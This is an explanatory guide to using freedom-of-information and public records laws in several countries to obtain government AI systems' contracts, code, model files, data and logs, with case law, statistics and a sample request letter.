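# Using public records law to examine AI systems

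## Public records law and the parts of an AI system

Public records laws, also called freedom of information laws, give people a right to request documents that public bodies hold. Journalists and researchers use them to examine the AI systems that governments use to score, rank and sort people. They request program code, trained models, data and paperwork, then read or test what they receive. Public bodies refuse many of these requests, often because the company that built the system claims a trade secret.

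The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to give welfare recipients a fraud risk score. Every year, the city fed the model hundreds of details about each recipient, from home address to mental health history to hobbies. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that recipients did not know how the city calculated their scores. The newsroom's reporters had no access to the model, so they requested it from the city. *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) counts more than 100 requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

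### The laws and whom they bind

The US federal Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. § 552) applies only to the executive branch. It does not cover Congress, the federal courts or the President's immediate staff, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains. Every US state has its own records law, as the reporter Todd Feathers noted in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). States, counties and cities run most welfare offices, police departments and schools, so state laws matter at least as much as the federal one for anyone studying AI.

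The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives the public access to documents of EU institutions. Requests to a city or national ministry fall under national law, such as Spain's transparency act, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2013), or the Dutch Open Government Act (Woo).

| Law | Bodies bound | Time for a first decision | Route after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
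| US Freedom of Information Act | Federal executive agencies | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | Agency head, optional mediation, federal court |
| US state records acts | State and local bodies | Differs by state | Differs by state |
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Public authorities | 20 working days, longer for weighing the public interest | Internal review, Information Commissioner, tribunal |
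| EU Regulation 1049/2001 | Parliament, Council, Commission and EU agencies | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases | Second application, then EU court or Ombudsman |
| Spain's transparency act | National, regional and local administrations, public universities, majority-public companies | One month, plus one for large or complex requests | Transparency Council (optional), court |
| France's code on relations between the public and the administration | State and local bodies, and private bodies that carry out a public service | One month | Commission on access to administrative documents, then court |
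| Dutch Open Government Act | Administrative bodies | Four weeks, plus two | Objection to the same body, then court |

With narrow exceptions such as the French one, these laws apply only to public bodies. A supplier's documents can be requested once a public body has them. The EU regulation covers documents an institution receives as well as those it writes, and the Spanish act covers whatever a body produces or acquires in its work. Spanish law also requires private firms that deliver public services to give the responsible public body the information it needs, though requesters still write to the public body. A company that builds a model but never deals with a government is not covered.

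### From request to court

People can request records by letter, email or online form. Under the US act, a request must reasonably describe the records, which a request for "everything on AI" is unlikely to do. The EU regulation and the Spanish act don't require requesters to give a reason. US agencies must supply a record in the format the requester names if they can readily reproduce it that way, so someone who needs a working file can ask for one instead of a printout. Agencies may charge journalists and academic researchers for copying but not for the search, and must reduce or waive the fee if release would add significantly to public understanding of government.

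The agency then searches its records. In the United States, it must make reasonable efforts to search electronic records, unless the search would significantly interfere with the operation of its information system.

If the search finds material from a supplier, the public body usually has to consult the supplier before releasing it. US agencies have this duty under an executive order that President Reagan signed in June 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). The agency notifies the supplier and gives it a reasonable time to object to specific portions and state its grounds. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing some days before it releases anything. It must also tell the requester that it is consulting the supplier. The US Labor Department's rule on *Confidential commercial information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), still applied the order in August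 2026.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK act, tells public authorities that they make the final decision on disclosure after consulting a supplier, and may disagree with it. But they may not guess at the supplier's concerns. Derry City Council withheld details of its airport agreement with Ryanair without asking the airline for its views, and in 2006 a tribunal declined to speculate about those views and found no evidence of harm.

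Consultation takes time. The Spanish act gives affected third parties 15 days to comment and suspends the deadline for a decision while they do. In the Netherlands, according to the text in VRNHN's *Bijlage A Wettelijk kader* (2026), a body that expects an objection holds back the records for two weeks after deciding to release them, and longer if someone asks a judge to intervene. A request for environmental reporting data, unrelated to AI, illustrates the pace. In its *Besluit op Woo-verzoek inzake e-MJV* (2026), the Dutch infrastructure ministry recorded that it acknowledged the request on 3 October 2025 and postponed its decision on 28 October. The requester gave formal notice of default on 14 November. The ministry announced the consultation of third parties only on 18 December, then extended their deadline to 15 January because of the holidays, by which time about fifteen weeks had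 passed without a decision.

An exemption is a legal ground on which a public body may, or must, withhold a record. Exemptions cover areas such as national security, personal privacy, internal deliberation, law enforcement and business secrets. An exemption for one paragraph does not normally justify withholding the whole document. US agencies, for example, must release any portion they can reasonably separate, and must mark how much they deleted and under which exemption. In practice, redaction can leave nothing readable. After asking about an algorithm that detects benefits fraud, Feathers published a picture of a spreadsheet with every cell blacked out.

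Some exemptions, which British lawyers call absolute, justify refusal whenever they apply. Others, called qualified, require a public interest test, which weighs the harm of disclosure against the public's interest in knowing. ICO's *The public interest test* sets out that a body may withhold information under a qualified exemption only if the case for secrecy outweighs the case for release, so it must disclose if the two are equal. Plausible suspicion of wrongdoing can strengthen the case for disclosure, but the requester's identity and motives generally don't matter. The distinction between absolute and qualified exemptions has large effects for AI systems because countries treat business information differently. Britain and the EU weigh it against the public interest. In the Netherlands, a decision of the Ministerie van VWS, the health ministry, treats business and manufacturing data that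 a company gave in confidence as an absolute ground for refusal. The trade secret exemption in the US federal act has no public interest test, although since 2016 agencies may invoke an exemption only where they reasonably foresee harm or where a law forbids disclosure.

A requester who is refused generally begins by appealing to the body that refused. A US agency must allow at least 90 days for this appeal and must tell the requester about a federal office's free mediation. In the EU, the requester files a second application, and if the institution misses the deadline to answer, that counts as a refusal the requester can take to court or to the Ombudsman. In the United States, a requester whose agency misses the time limit can sue without appealing internally first. The US judge considers the case afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and requires the agency to justify its refusal.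 Requesters who win can recover legal fees, but few freelance reporters can count on that when they decide whether to sue, and deadlines that take a lawsuit to enforce mainly help people with lawyers.

### The parts of an AI system

"The algorithm" is a poor description of a record in a public records request because an AI system in a public office has several parts. Different parties often hold these parts, and each part helps answer different questions.

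An AI system's source code is the human-readable text of its programs. A system that learns from examples usually has at least two programs. One trains the model on the examples, and the other converts the raw entries for a new case into numbers and computes an output. That conversion can hide important choices, such as how to treat a blank field. The training program saves what the model learned in a model file, as a set of numbers or branching rules. Anyone with that file and the code that runs it can get a score for an invented person, then change one detail and compare the new score.

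Training data are the examples from which a model learned, such as past benefit files for a fraud model. They show which groups of people were common in those examples and which were rare. They also raise the most serious privacy objections of any part of the system, because they describe real people. Each example has a label, the answer recorded as correct, such as fraud or no fraud. In a fraud file, the label records what an investigator concluded. If investigators spent years looking harder at one neighbourhood, the labels will show more fraud there, and a model trained on them will treat an address there as a warning sign even if the code has no errors.

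Documentation is everything written about the system: contracts, specifications, lists of input variables, manuals and accuracy tests. The chapter *Freedom of Information* (2025), in the book *Combatting the Code*, discusses records laws in the United States, Britain and Australia as a possible way to obtain both documentation and software. One document can also show requesters what else to ask for. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, obtained several agencies' contracts for the company Pondera's fraud detection product. The contracts required Pondera to deliver validation tests. Feathers reported that agencies stonewalled or called the test results proprietary when the center asked for them.

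Logs record the system's use, including its inputs and outputs, the date and sometimes what the official did next. With enough logs, a researcher can compare scores with outcomes without access to the model. Some systems keep no logs or delete them quickly.

### Three kinds of system

How much a reader can learn from a system's source code depends on where the system's behaviour comes from. In a fixed-rule program, it comes from rules that people wrote. For example, a housing benefit calculator might subtract 30 percent of household income from the rent limit and pay nothing if the result is negative. A reader with the code and the tables of amounts it uses can work out any applicant's payment by hand and spot a mistake in the formula.

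A statistical scoring model splits the behaviour between code and model file. Take an invented fraud model with two inputs. The code computes a sum z, then turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose the file supplies these numbers:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed appointments) + 1.2 × (earlier investigations)

Someone with two missed appointments and one earlier investigation gets z = −0.2 and a score of 0.45. If the weight on missed appointments is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the same code gives that person z = −1.4 and a score of 0.20. A requester who receives only the code learns which inputs the model uses and the form of the calculation, but not whether a missed appointment matters a great deal or barely at all. With two inputs, the requester can find that out by reading the model file. A file with hundreds of inputs and hundreds of branching rules is too complex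 for a person to follow by reading, so they have to run it.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A few hundred lines of code can be enough to run one. The code specifies a general arrangement of multiplications and additions, and it stays the same whether the model is trained on legal texts or cooking forums. Training changes the weights, the learned numbers in the model file. There are billions of them (70 billion, at two bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes), and no single weight corresponds to a rule that a reader could look up. Reading the code therefore reveals almost nothing about how the model will answer a question on housing benefit. Someone with the weights would have to run the model on many questions to find out, because wording and random variation change the output. A requester will usually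 learn more than either the code or the weights can show from the instructions the office gave the chatbot and the logs of its conversations.

Scholars have concluded from difficulties like these that disclosing code or models does little for accountability. *Access to Algorithms* (2020), by the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba, argues that they gave up on disclosure too soon. The obstacles she described in government came less from sophisticated methods than from automation and the hiring of private suppliers. Michigan's unemployment fraud system MiDAS fits her account. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, and ten years after its launch a lawyer who represented some of them told Feathers that he still did not know whether he had seen the formal algorithm. Her argument seems right for fixed rules and simple scoring models, because disclosing them yields answers, but it applies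 poorly to language models, which she was not writing about.

### Why suppliers claim trade secrets

The ICO's definition of a trade secret, based on UK regulations of 2018, has three conditions: people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it; its secrecy gives it commercial value, so that disclosure would harm the owner or help rivals; and the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A British tribunal added that the term suggests "something technical, unique and achieved with a degree of difficulty and investment".

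Most records laws also protect confidential commercial information that a business has given to a public body, even if it is not a trade secret. The UK act separates the two under the heading *Commercial interests*. Trade secrets fall under the exemption without proof of harm. For other information, the authority must show that release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests, and the ICO expects it to demonstrate a link between the particular information and the particular harm. Both classes are subject to the public interest test. The US act puts both in a single exemption, and American courts have their own tests of what is confidential.

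Suppliers have reason to object to release because a rival with the model file could run the product without paying for the data and labour that produced it, and release to one requester is in effect release to everyone. They also have reason to object because, under the definition, protection lasts only while the owner takes steps to keep the information secret. A company that doesn't protest a release weakens its claim against the next person who copies the product. Suppliers therefore write secrecy into their contracts, and Bloch-Wehba found that governments frequently answered requests by asserting that the information was proprietary.

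A trade secret claim fits some parts of an AI system much better than others. A model file and the code that trained it can meet all three of the ICO's conditions. A list of input variables is a weaker candidate, especially where competing products use similar ones. An accuracy test is weaker still, because a supplier may lose customers when a bad result becomes public, but that is different from a competitor learning how to build the product. Under the UK act, the supplier might still argue that the lost sales harm its commercial interests, and the authority would then have to weigh that harm against the public's interest in knowing how often the system is wrong.

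## Finding the system and deciding what to request

A requester first has to find the system and learn what the office calls it, because staff who know a product by its brand name may find nothing under "algorithm". US federal agencies closed nearly 30 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal year 2025 by replying that they had no records, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The choice of records also matters, because a supplier can justify keeping a model file secret more easily than an accuracy test.

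### Traces of a purchase

Public bodies buy many of their AI systems, and these purchases create documents. A tender specification describes what the office wants the system to do and often which data it will supply. The contract lists the product, supplier, price and deliverables. Budgets contain less detail, but a yearly licence fee can reveal an unannounced product. Deliverables are especially useful because they point to other documents to request, such as the validation tests in the Pondera contracts.

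Suppliers also advertise their customers. In its promotional material, FAST Enterprises, one of the main companies behind Michigan's MiDAS system, named six other states that use its unemployment software. Feathers could not establish whether all six use it to detect fraud, but a requester could ask each state.

Official announcements can also reveal a system to ask about. In May 2025 the head of the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to spread AI through the agency, and on 2 June the agency launched a chatbot called Elsa. Within ten days at least three requesters had asked for records about it, according to Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* (2025). The article draws on the request logs that many agencies publish. These logs are worth reading before writing a new request, because someone may already have the records.

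Audit reports and catalogues of databases can fill gaps. Since 2015, California has required local governments to publish a catalogue of the information systems they use, with some exceptions. *Freedom of the Database* (Anderson and Wiley, 2021) gives the example of Salinas, a city of about 156,000 people with at least nine such systems. US federal agencies must publish a notice for each system of records they keep on individuals. These lists describe databases, not AI, but a model that scores people needs data, so a database of benefit investigations is a good place to start asking about AI.

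### Official registers

Some governments now publish lists of their AI systems. The lists are useful for finding systems, but none is complete.

The largest inventory of government AI uses is the US federal one. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, which classed 445 of them as high-impact. The entries often name the supplier, and 102 of them involve a version of Microsoft's Copilot. A requester can use the supplier's name to search for the contract.

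Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies, not 56, and reports a 69 percent rise from 2024, compared with Government Executive's 105 percent. Brookings uses a 2024 total of about 2,130, while Government Executive uses 1,757. Neither rate reliably measures how much agencies' use of AI grew, because the reporting rules also changed.

The inventory has large gaps by design. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report, and other agencies leave out national security uses. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also lets agencies cover many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products with a yearly certificate that such uses exist. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an individual entry for those products only if the use is high-impact. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI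 Use for Law Enforcement* notes that the Justice Department acknowledged withholding some information from its list. Brookings adds that the lists omit AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit.

Missing information in the inventories can also help a requester. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lack some of the information that OMB requires about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals. Each blank field corresponds to a document that the agency ought to have, and a requester can ask for it by name. The definition of a high-impact system also became narrower between 2024 and 2025. An entry used to count if the AI significantly influenced an outcome, but now the AI must be the principal basis for it. Brookings found 32 systems that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement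 systems at the Justice Department. The 2024 list still shows the old classification, so a requester can ask for the memo that explains the change. An earlier audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, recommended that 15 agencies complete their inventories.

The Dutch algorithm register is smaller but covers local government. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. The Dutch government had counted 675 descriptions at the start of 2025, so the register more than doubled in seventeen months. Coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had 69 entries and Rotterdam 28, Maastricht had joined without publishing any, and Aalsmeer had not joined.

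No one knows how many algorithms are missing from the register. *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024), by the Dutch transparency group Open State, estimated that it covered 2 percent of the government algorithms with a significant impact. If that estimate was right, the register's growth since then would bring its coverage to around 4 percent. Counts from individual offices are firmer. In a 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch government reported that the tax administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35, while customs had published all 48 of its algorithms. Someone interested in Dutch tax enforcement could request the tax administration's internal list of the unpublished ones.

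Britain's list contains algorithmic transparency records, standard forms in which public bodies describe a tool and its purpose. It had 125 records in April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Central departments and their associated public bodies have had to publish records since 2025, but the government promised to finish by the end of that year only for tools that departments had identified by March. Councils and police forces don't have to publish records. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also lets bodies withhold sensitive information.

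A records request can help check how complete a register of AI systems is. Someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the ministry responsible for the British register, for every record that police forces had submitted. The department's *Response* listed two, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police and one from West Midlands Police, both already online. So if a police tool is missing from the British register, that is no evidence that a force does not use it.

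The EU's database of high-risk AI systems does not exist yet. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to register such systems before selling them or putting them into service, and public authorities to register their use of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* (2026). The law's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes ones for employment, education and access to essential services. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Because the amendment did not move the separate article on registration, Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats the duty to register as formally in force since 2 August 2026. But suppliers have nowhere to register,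 because the Commission plans to set up the database only in the second half of 2027, according to a July report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026).

Even then, much will be missing. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* shows that entries for police, migration and border systems will go into a non-public section with fewer fields. The rules generally don't apply to systems already in use before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives authorities and suppliers until 2 August 2030 to make older public-sector systems comply. Many welfare and school systems may therefore stay out of the database for years. Meanwhile, requesters in most of the EU will depend on national registers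 and contracts.

### What to ask for

This table lists refusals that a requester should prepare for, though not every office will make them. The last column gives a narrower request to send if the office refuses, or alongside the main request.

| Record | Question it answers | Refusal to expect | Ask for instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and tender specification | Who built the system, and what did they promise? | Confidential prices or terms | The contract without prices, and the list of deliverables |
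| Manual and staff training material | What does an official see, and what should they do with it? | Supplier's trade secret or copyright; police methods | The office's own instructions to staff |
| Variable list | Which facts about a person can change the result? | People could cheat the system; trade secret | Categories of data, and agreements to obtain data from other offices |
| Evaluation report | How often is the system wrong, and about whom? | Trade secret; internal deliberation | Error rates alone, and the memo in which the office accepted the system |
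| Source code | How does the program turn entries into an output? | Trade secret; security; the office does not hold it | The written formula, the tables of amounts and the technical specification |
| Model file | What score would an invented person get? | Trade secret; the file is not a record | A printed list of weights, and results of test cases that someone has already run |
| Training data | Whose cases did the model learn from, and who labelled them? | Privacy | Counts by group and label, and the guide to the data fields |
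| Outputs | Whom does the system flag, and were the flags right? | Privacy; extracting data would create a new record | Scores and outcomes without names, or monthly totals that the office already compiles |
| Prompts and chat logs | What did the office tell a chatbot to do, and how do staff use it? | Internal deliberation; security; privacy | The policy on chatbot use, or one official's logs for one week |

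Evaluation reports deserve more attention than they usually get because they show whether a system works, which is what most people want to know. If the office replies that it has none, that is also a finding, because it means officials have relied on the system without keeping a record of any test.

Requests collected by Law Street Media show how wording affects the result. A law firm asked the Food and Drug Administration for manuals, policies, handbooks and standard operating procedures about a tool called Elsa, all of which are types of document that staff can find. An advocacy group asked for all records of the tool's "development, analysis, and discussion", which covers years of email and makes a refusal on grounds of internal deliberation more likely. Michael Keller, a *New York Times* reporter, kept the search manageable by limiting a request for chat transcripts to one named person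 at the Treasury. He also listed the chatbots that person might have used, which makes it harder for an office to overlook a log.

Several offices may hold the same document. The White House is outside the federal act, so a reporter from the news site Motherboard asked the Office of Science and Technology Policy for its papers on a White House technology event. The office released nine pages and withheld 27, according to MuckRock's *How to FOIA secret algorithms and White House summits*. For an AI system, a requester could try the purchasing department, the auditor and a neighbouring city with the same supplier.

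### What large batches of requests produced

Three groups of researchers have sent public records requests about algorithms in bulk. Their results are the best available indication of how often such requests succeed, but the groups asked for different things at different times.

The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent dozens of requests in 23 US states to find out how private companies' algorithms affect public policy. According to a 2017 account by MuckRock, a site that helps people file requests and publishes the results, many governments replied that they had no relevant records. If that is true, they have no written record of why they chose a tool or how they use it. Others said a contract stopped them from releasing some or all of the information. "You can really see who held the pen in the contracting process," said Goodman, who concluded that governments had neglected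 their own interests when they signed.

Katherine Fink, a media scholar at Pace University, studied how US federal agencies answered requests for algorithms and compared their answers with statutes, advisory opinions and court rulings. She found both the policies and the practice inconsistent. Requesters therefore have reason to send the same request to several agencies, since one may release what another withholds.

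Both studies predate the 2020 executive order that first required federal agencies to list their AI uses, as well as the recent growth in suppliers and chatbots. Their findings about why requests fail still seem right, but their refusal rates are not a reliable guide to current ones.

The Lighthouse Reports requests, which ended in 2023, are the best guide to the chance of getting a model. After two years, the reporters had obtained code only from Rotterdam, which did not release the model file until a court case looked likely. Fewer than one request in a hundred yielded code or a model file. The rate is low partly because the reporters asked governments all over Europe for the three items that are hardest to get (code, model file and training data). Rotterdam had stopped using its model in 2021, so it had less reason to fear that claimants would game the model. Requesters may do better with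 a system that an office has retired.

Low numbers also reflect what people don't ask for. Staff at the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not request Pondera's code or training data, and Feathers doesn't request them in most cases, because US agencies and appeal bodies have often held that they need not be released. Many agencies never answered the center's requests, even for simpler records. It is hard to tell how many US offices would release code, since experienced requesters have largely given up asking.

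Ordinary data can also be hard to get. In a 2021 study, Anderson and Wiley sent requests of varying complexity to 44 public universities and received the data free and in a usable format in slightly more than a quarter of cases. Anyone who plans to test a system from its scores may therefore have trouble getting them. Governments have argued that extracting part of a database creates a new record, which the law does not require them to create, or that a copy would infringe the copyright in the database software. A requester can avoid the argument about new records by first asking for the list of fields in the database and any reports it already produces.

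### Time and fees

US federal agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, the most ever and about 14 percent more than the year before. The backlog of overdue requests grew by 27 percent to 339,671, according to the Department of Justice. Over the same year, the number of full-time staff handling requests at 25 large agencies fell by 16 percent, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that mediates disputes over requests.

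Requests that agencies classed as simple took 49 days on average, up from 23 days in 2015, and averages vary widely between agencies. Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. He adds that many reporters no longer use the federal act for anything with a shorter deadline than a book.

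A request for a model will rarely be simple. Agencies put requests on the complex track if they need several searches or consultations, and they finished about three quarters of those within 100 days in 2025. An internal appeal added 94 days on average, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled during the year. Someone who asks for a model file and meets an objection from the supplier should plan for a year or more. Even Rotterdam, which was comparatively willing, negotiated for about a year before handing over the file.

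*People are requesting more government records than ever* (Massoglia, 2026) reports that state deadlines run from a few days to about a month, but the actual wait can reach hundreds of days or even years. Massoglia, MuckRock's editor, also warns about letters asking whether a requester is "still interested", because agencies often close the case days later if they get no reply. Requesters should set a calendar reminder and reply at once.

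Federal agencies fully granted 12.1 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal year 2024 and 9.5 percent in 2025. The exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information accounted for 0.68 percent of all the exemptions that agencies cited, but this figure doesn't show how often they cite it for requests about AI. The Department of Homeland Security alone receives 60 percent of all federal requests, and few of those are likely to concern a company's software.

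Federal fees are usually a minor problem. Agencies collected about $2.5 million in 2025, which was less than $1.50 for each request they received and 0.38 percent of what it cost to run the request system. Other governments can charge far more. When the newsroom ProPublica asked US public universities for records of professors' outside income, nearly 30 of them refused or tried to charge onerous fees. Lighthouse Reports also spent scarce funds on requests in Ireland, where it found that authorities increasingly pass their costs on to journalists. A requester can limit the risk by stating a maximum fee in the request letter and asking for an estimate if the charge would exceed it.

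### A model request

This request concerns an invented city's tenancy fraud model. The request has three parts, which run from documents to the model file. A requester can send them as separate letters so that a supplier's objection to releasing the code does not delay the release of the contract. Sending the first part alone also helps because the contract and manual often give the exact names of the files to ask for in the third part.

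> Under the state public records act, I request the following records about the tenancy fraud model that the Housing Department bought under contract 2023-118. Part 1 covers documents: (1) the tender specification, contract, amendments and list of deliverables; (2) the manuals, training slides and written instructions that staff use when they act on a score; (3) the list of input variables, with an explanation of each; and (4) every test, by the city or the supplier, of the model's accuracy or of differences in its results between groups of tenants. Part 2 covers data: (5) for each score from 2025, the score, the month, the tenant's age band, whether an investigation followed, and its result, without names, addresses or case numbers; and (6) any existing table that counts the training examples by year, age band and label. Part 3 covers code and the model: (7) the source code that prepares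 the inputs and calculates the score; and (8) the model file, in the format in which the city runs it, with its version number and a list of the software it needs. Please send spreadsheets and code in their original electronic format, and release each part without waiting for the others. If you withhold anything, please release the remainder, mark each deletion and name the exemption. If the supplier objects, please tell me which items the objection covers. If the city does not hold item 7 or item 8, please tell me who does, and send the contract clause on the city's access to it. I am a journalist and request a fee waiver, because these records would help the public understand how the city chooses which tenants to investigate. If you refuse the waiver, please send me an estimate before you incur costs above $50.

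## When code and trained models count as records

An office can refuse a request for source code or a model file without citing an exemption such as trade secrets. It can reply that software is not a record, or that it does not hold the file. If either reply is upheld, the office need not show harm, weigh the public interest or release part of the material, because those duties apply only to records that the law covers. In US federal court, at least, the agency has to prove that the material is not an agency record.

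### Software in the US federal courts

The US federal act defines a record as information that an agency keeps in any format, including electronic, but it does not mention software. The Department of Justice guide explains that courts decide whether a particular program is a record by looking at what it is and does. Two district court rulings from the 1990s reached opposite conclusions.

In *Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton v. DHHS* (1993), a law firm was defending the maker of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement that health authorities had linked to a rare illness. The firm had asked the Centers for Disease Control for programs that agency researcher Rossanne Philen wrote to study impurities in the supplement. The federal district court in Washington ruled that the programs were records, rejecting the agency's argument that a program is only a list of instructions for handling a database.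 The judge found that Philen's programs, unlike generic word-processing software, were "uniquely suited" to the study's data and so preserved information about the study. But he let the agency withhold them as internal deliberation because they also reflected Philen's judgment about which facts mattered.

John Gilmore, a civil liberties advocate, asked the Department of Energy in December 1993 for CLERVER, a video conferencing program, and its source code. Sandia Corporation, the private contractor that ran a national laboratory for the department, owned the program. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), the federal district court for Northern California upheld the department's refusal on several grounds. It found that the department did not control CLERVER because it had only a licence to use it. It also found that CLERVER would not be a record even if the department owned it, because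 the program revealed nothing about how the department worked or made decisions. Gilmore's settlement covered only a separate claim about the department's delays and left the refusal in place, according to *gilmore v doe* (2000), a notice published with the settlement.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The judge in *Gilmore* distinguished CLERVER from the Philen programs and from a program the Commerce Department had used to decide how to perform audits, which an earlier court had treated as a record. A model that ranks benefit claimants for investigation is much closer to the audit program than to CLERVER. An off-the-shelf chatbot is closer to CLERVER, although the instructions an office writes for it are not. The requirement that a record reveal something about an agency's decisions is open to challenge, since the judge acknowledged that it does not appear in the statute,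 but it favours people requesting fraud models.

The *Cleary* ruling also affects models that an office retrains. The Centers for Disease Control had only a modified version of one study's original database. The judge ordered the agency to release that version, which existed when the firm made its request, but not to rebuild the original. By the same reasoning, a city that overwrites its fraud model every year would not have to reconstruct the version that scored people three years ago. Requesters therefore have a reason to ask early and to ask for the version number.

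### State laws and the French code

Many US states have settled by statute or official opinion whether software is a public record. *Computer software*, a state-by-state guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, shows that their answers differ widely.

| Position on software | States | What follows for a requester |
|---|---|---|
| Not a record | Colorado, Oklahoma, Massachusetts; California for software that agencies develop | Ask for data, manuals and test results instead |
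| Programs are exempt, but data and formulas are not | Idaho, Oregon | Ask for the formula and its numbers; in Oregon, also argue the public interest |
| A record, with exceptions | Florida, Virginia, Pennsylvania | Expect a refusal based on a licence, a supplier's rights or security |

Massachusetts officials reasoned in 1996 that a program is a tool for processing data, not a record. That makes sense for a program that stores and retrieves files, but much less for one that selects which files an investigator opens, because the program's rules are then in effect the office's policy.

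The city of San Jose sponsored California's software exclusion in 1988 because companies were requesting its mapping software and the city wanted to recover the development cost. The current text, *California Government Code § 7922.585* (2021), covers software "developed by a state or local agency" and allows the agency to sell or license it. Read literally, it does not cover software developed by a supplier, so an agency would probably need another legal ground to withhold that software.

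France's code on relations between the public and the administration lists source code among administrative documents, alongside reports, statistics and correspondence. A French office therefore cannot argue, as a Spanish ministry did, that code is not a document, and needs an exemption to withhold it. The list does not mention trained models, but it is not exhaustive, which leaves room to argue that they are administrative documents too.

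### Is a model file a program or a dataset?

No court is known to have decided whether a trained model file is itself a record. The answer could determine whether an agency must release the file in a state like California. The law there excludes software that an agency developed, but it requires the agency to release data in the format it holds, for the cost of copying, unless an exemption applies.

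The best guide is *Sierra Club v. Superior Court of Orange County* (2013), a Supreme Court of California case about map data. Orange County kept a database of more than 640,000 land parcels, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for a copy that mapping software could read. The county offered PDF files or paper but demanded a licence fee for the usable format, arguing that the database was part of a "computer mapping system" and so counted as software. The court rejected that argument. It held that software meant the programs, and that data does not become software because a particular program can read it. Almost all stored data is formatted for some program, so the county's reading would have left agencies with almost no duty to release data in its existing format.

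Like the parcel database, a model file does nothing until a separate program reads it. But the parcel database recorded facts about land, while the numbers in a model file are produced by a training program and are useful only for making another program produce scores. The Supreme Court of California also noted that a state criminal law of 1987 had defined software to include "related data", so a broader definition was available. Some model formats are harder to classify because they store executable code with the numbers, but a requester can ask for the numbers alone.

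The argument is easier in Idaho and Oregon, where the definition of a computer program excludes the mathematical or statistical formulas that someone would need to produce the same results by hand. The weighted sum in the invented two-input fraud model is such a formula, and the weights are part of it. The argument weakens as models grow. Nobody could work through a language model's billions of weights by hand, and a judge might decide that the legislature did not have such models in mind.

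*The Markup v. Ohio Dept. of Job & Family Servs* (2023) came closest to addressing whether code and trained models count as records. The requester, Feathers, had asked for documents about the Google Fraud Dashboard, which the state's unemployment agency uses to flag suspicious claims. The agency first refused most of the request, saying it sought information rather than records, but later dropped that objection. The special master, a court official who recommends a decision, started from the rule that software is usually just a means of reaching records. The Dashboard was different because the agency had chosen its factors, weights and thresholds. Those choices documented the agency's policy, so documents that showed them were records. However, the special master found that an Ohio exemption for the configuration of critical systems covered most of the details.

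This reasoning is strongest for a threshold that an official sets, such as the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. It is weaker for a weight that a training program calculated from past cases, since no official chose that number. But officials chose to act on the result, and the model file may be the only exact statement of the rule they apply. For a scoring model built for one office, this seems a better reason to treat the file as a record than any comparison with programs or maps. A general-purpose language model used by thousands of customers reveals little about any one of them, so the *Gilmore* objection is stronger there.

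### When the supplier has the file

Under the US federal act, an agency record is one that the agency created or obtained and that it controlled at the time of the request. The Department of Justice guide lists four factors that the federal appeals court in Washington considers in judging control:

- whether the document's creator meant to keep control of it;
- whether the agency can use and dispose of it freely;
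- how far agency staff have read or relied on it;
- how far the agency has integrated it into its files.

The court has said that actual use is often the decisive factor. That helps requesters, because an agency may rely every day on a model that its licence forbids it to share. The *Gilmore* judge gave the licence much more weight, and treated restrictions on use as enough to show that the agency lacked control.

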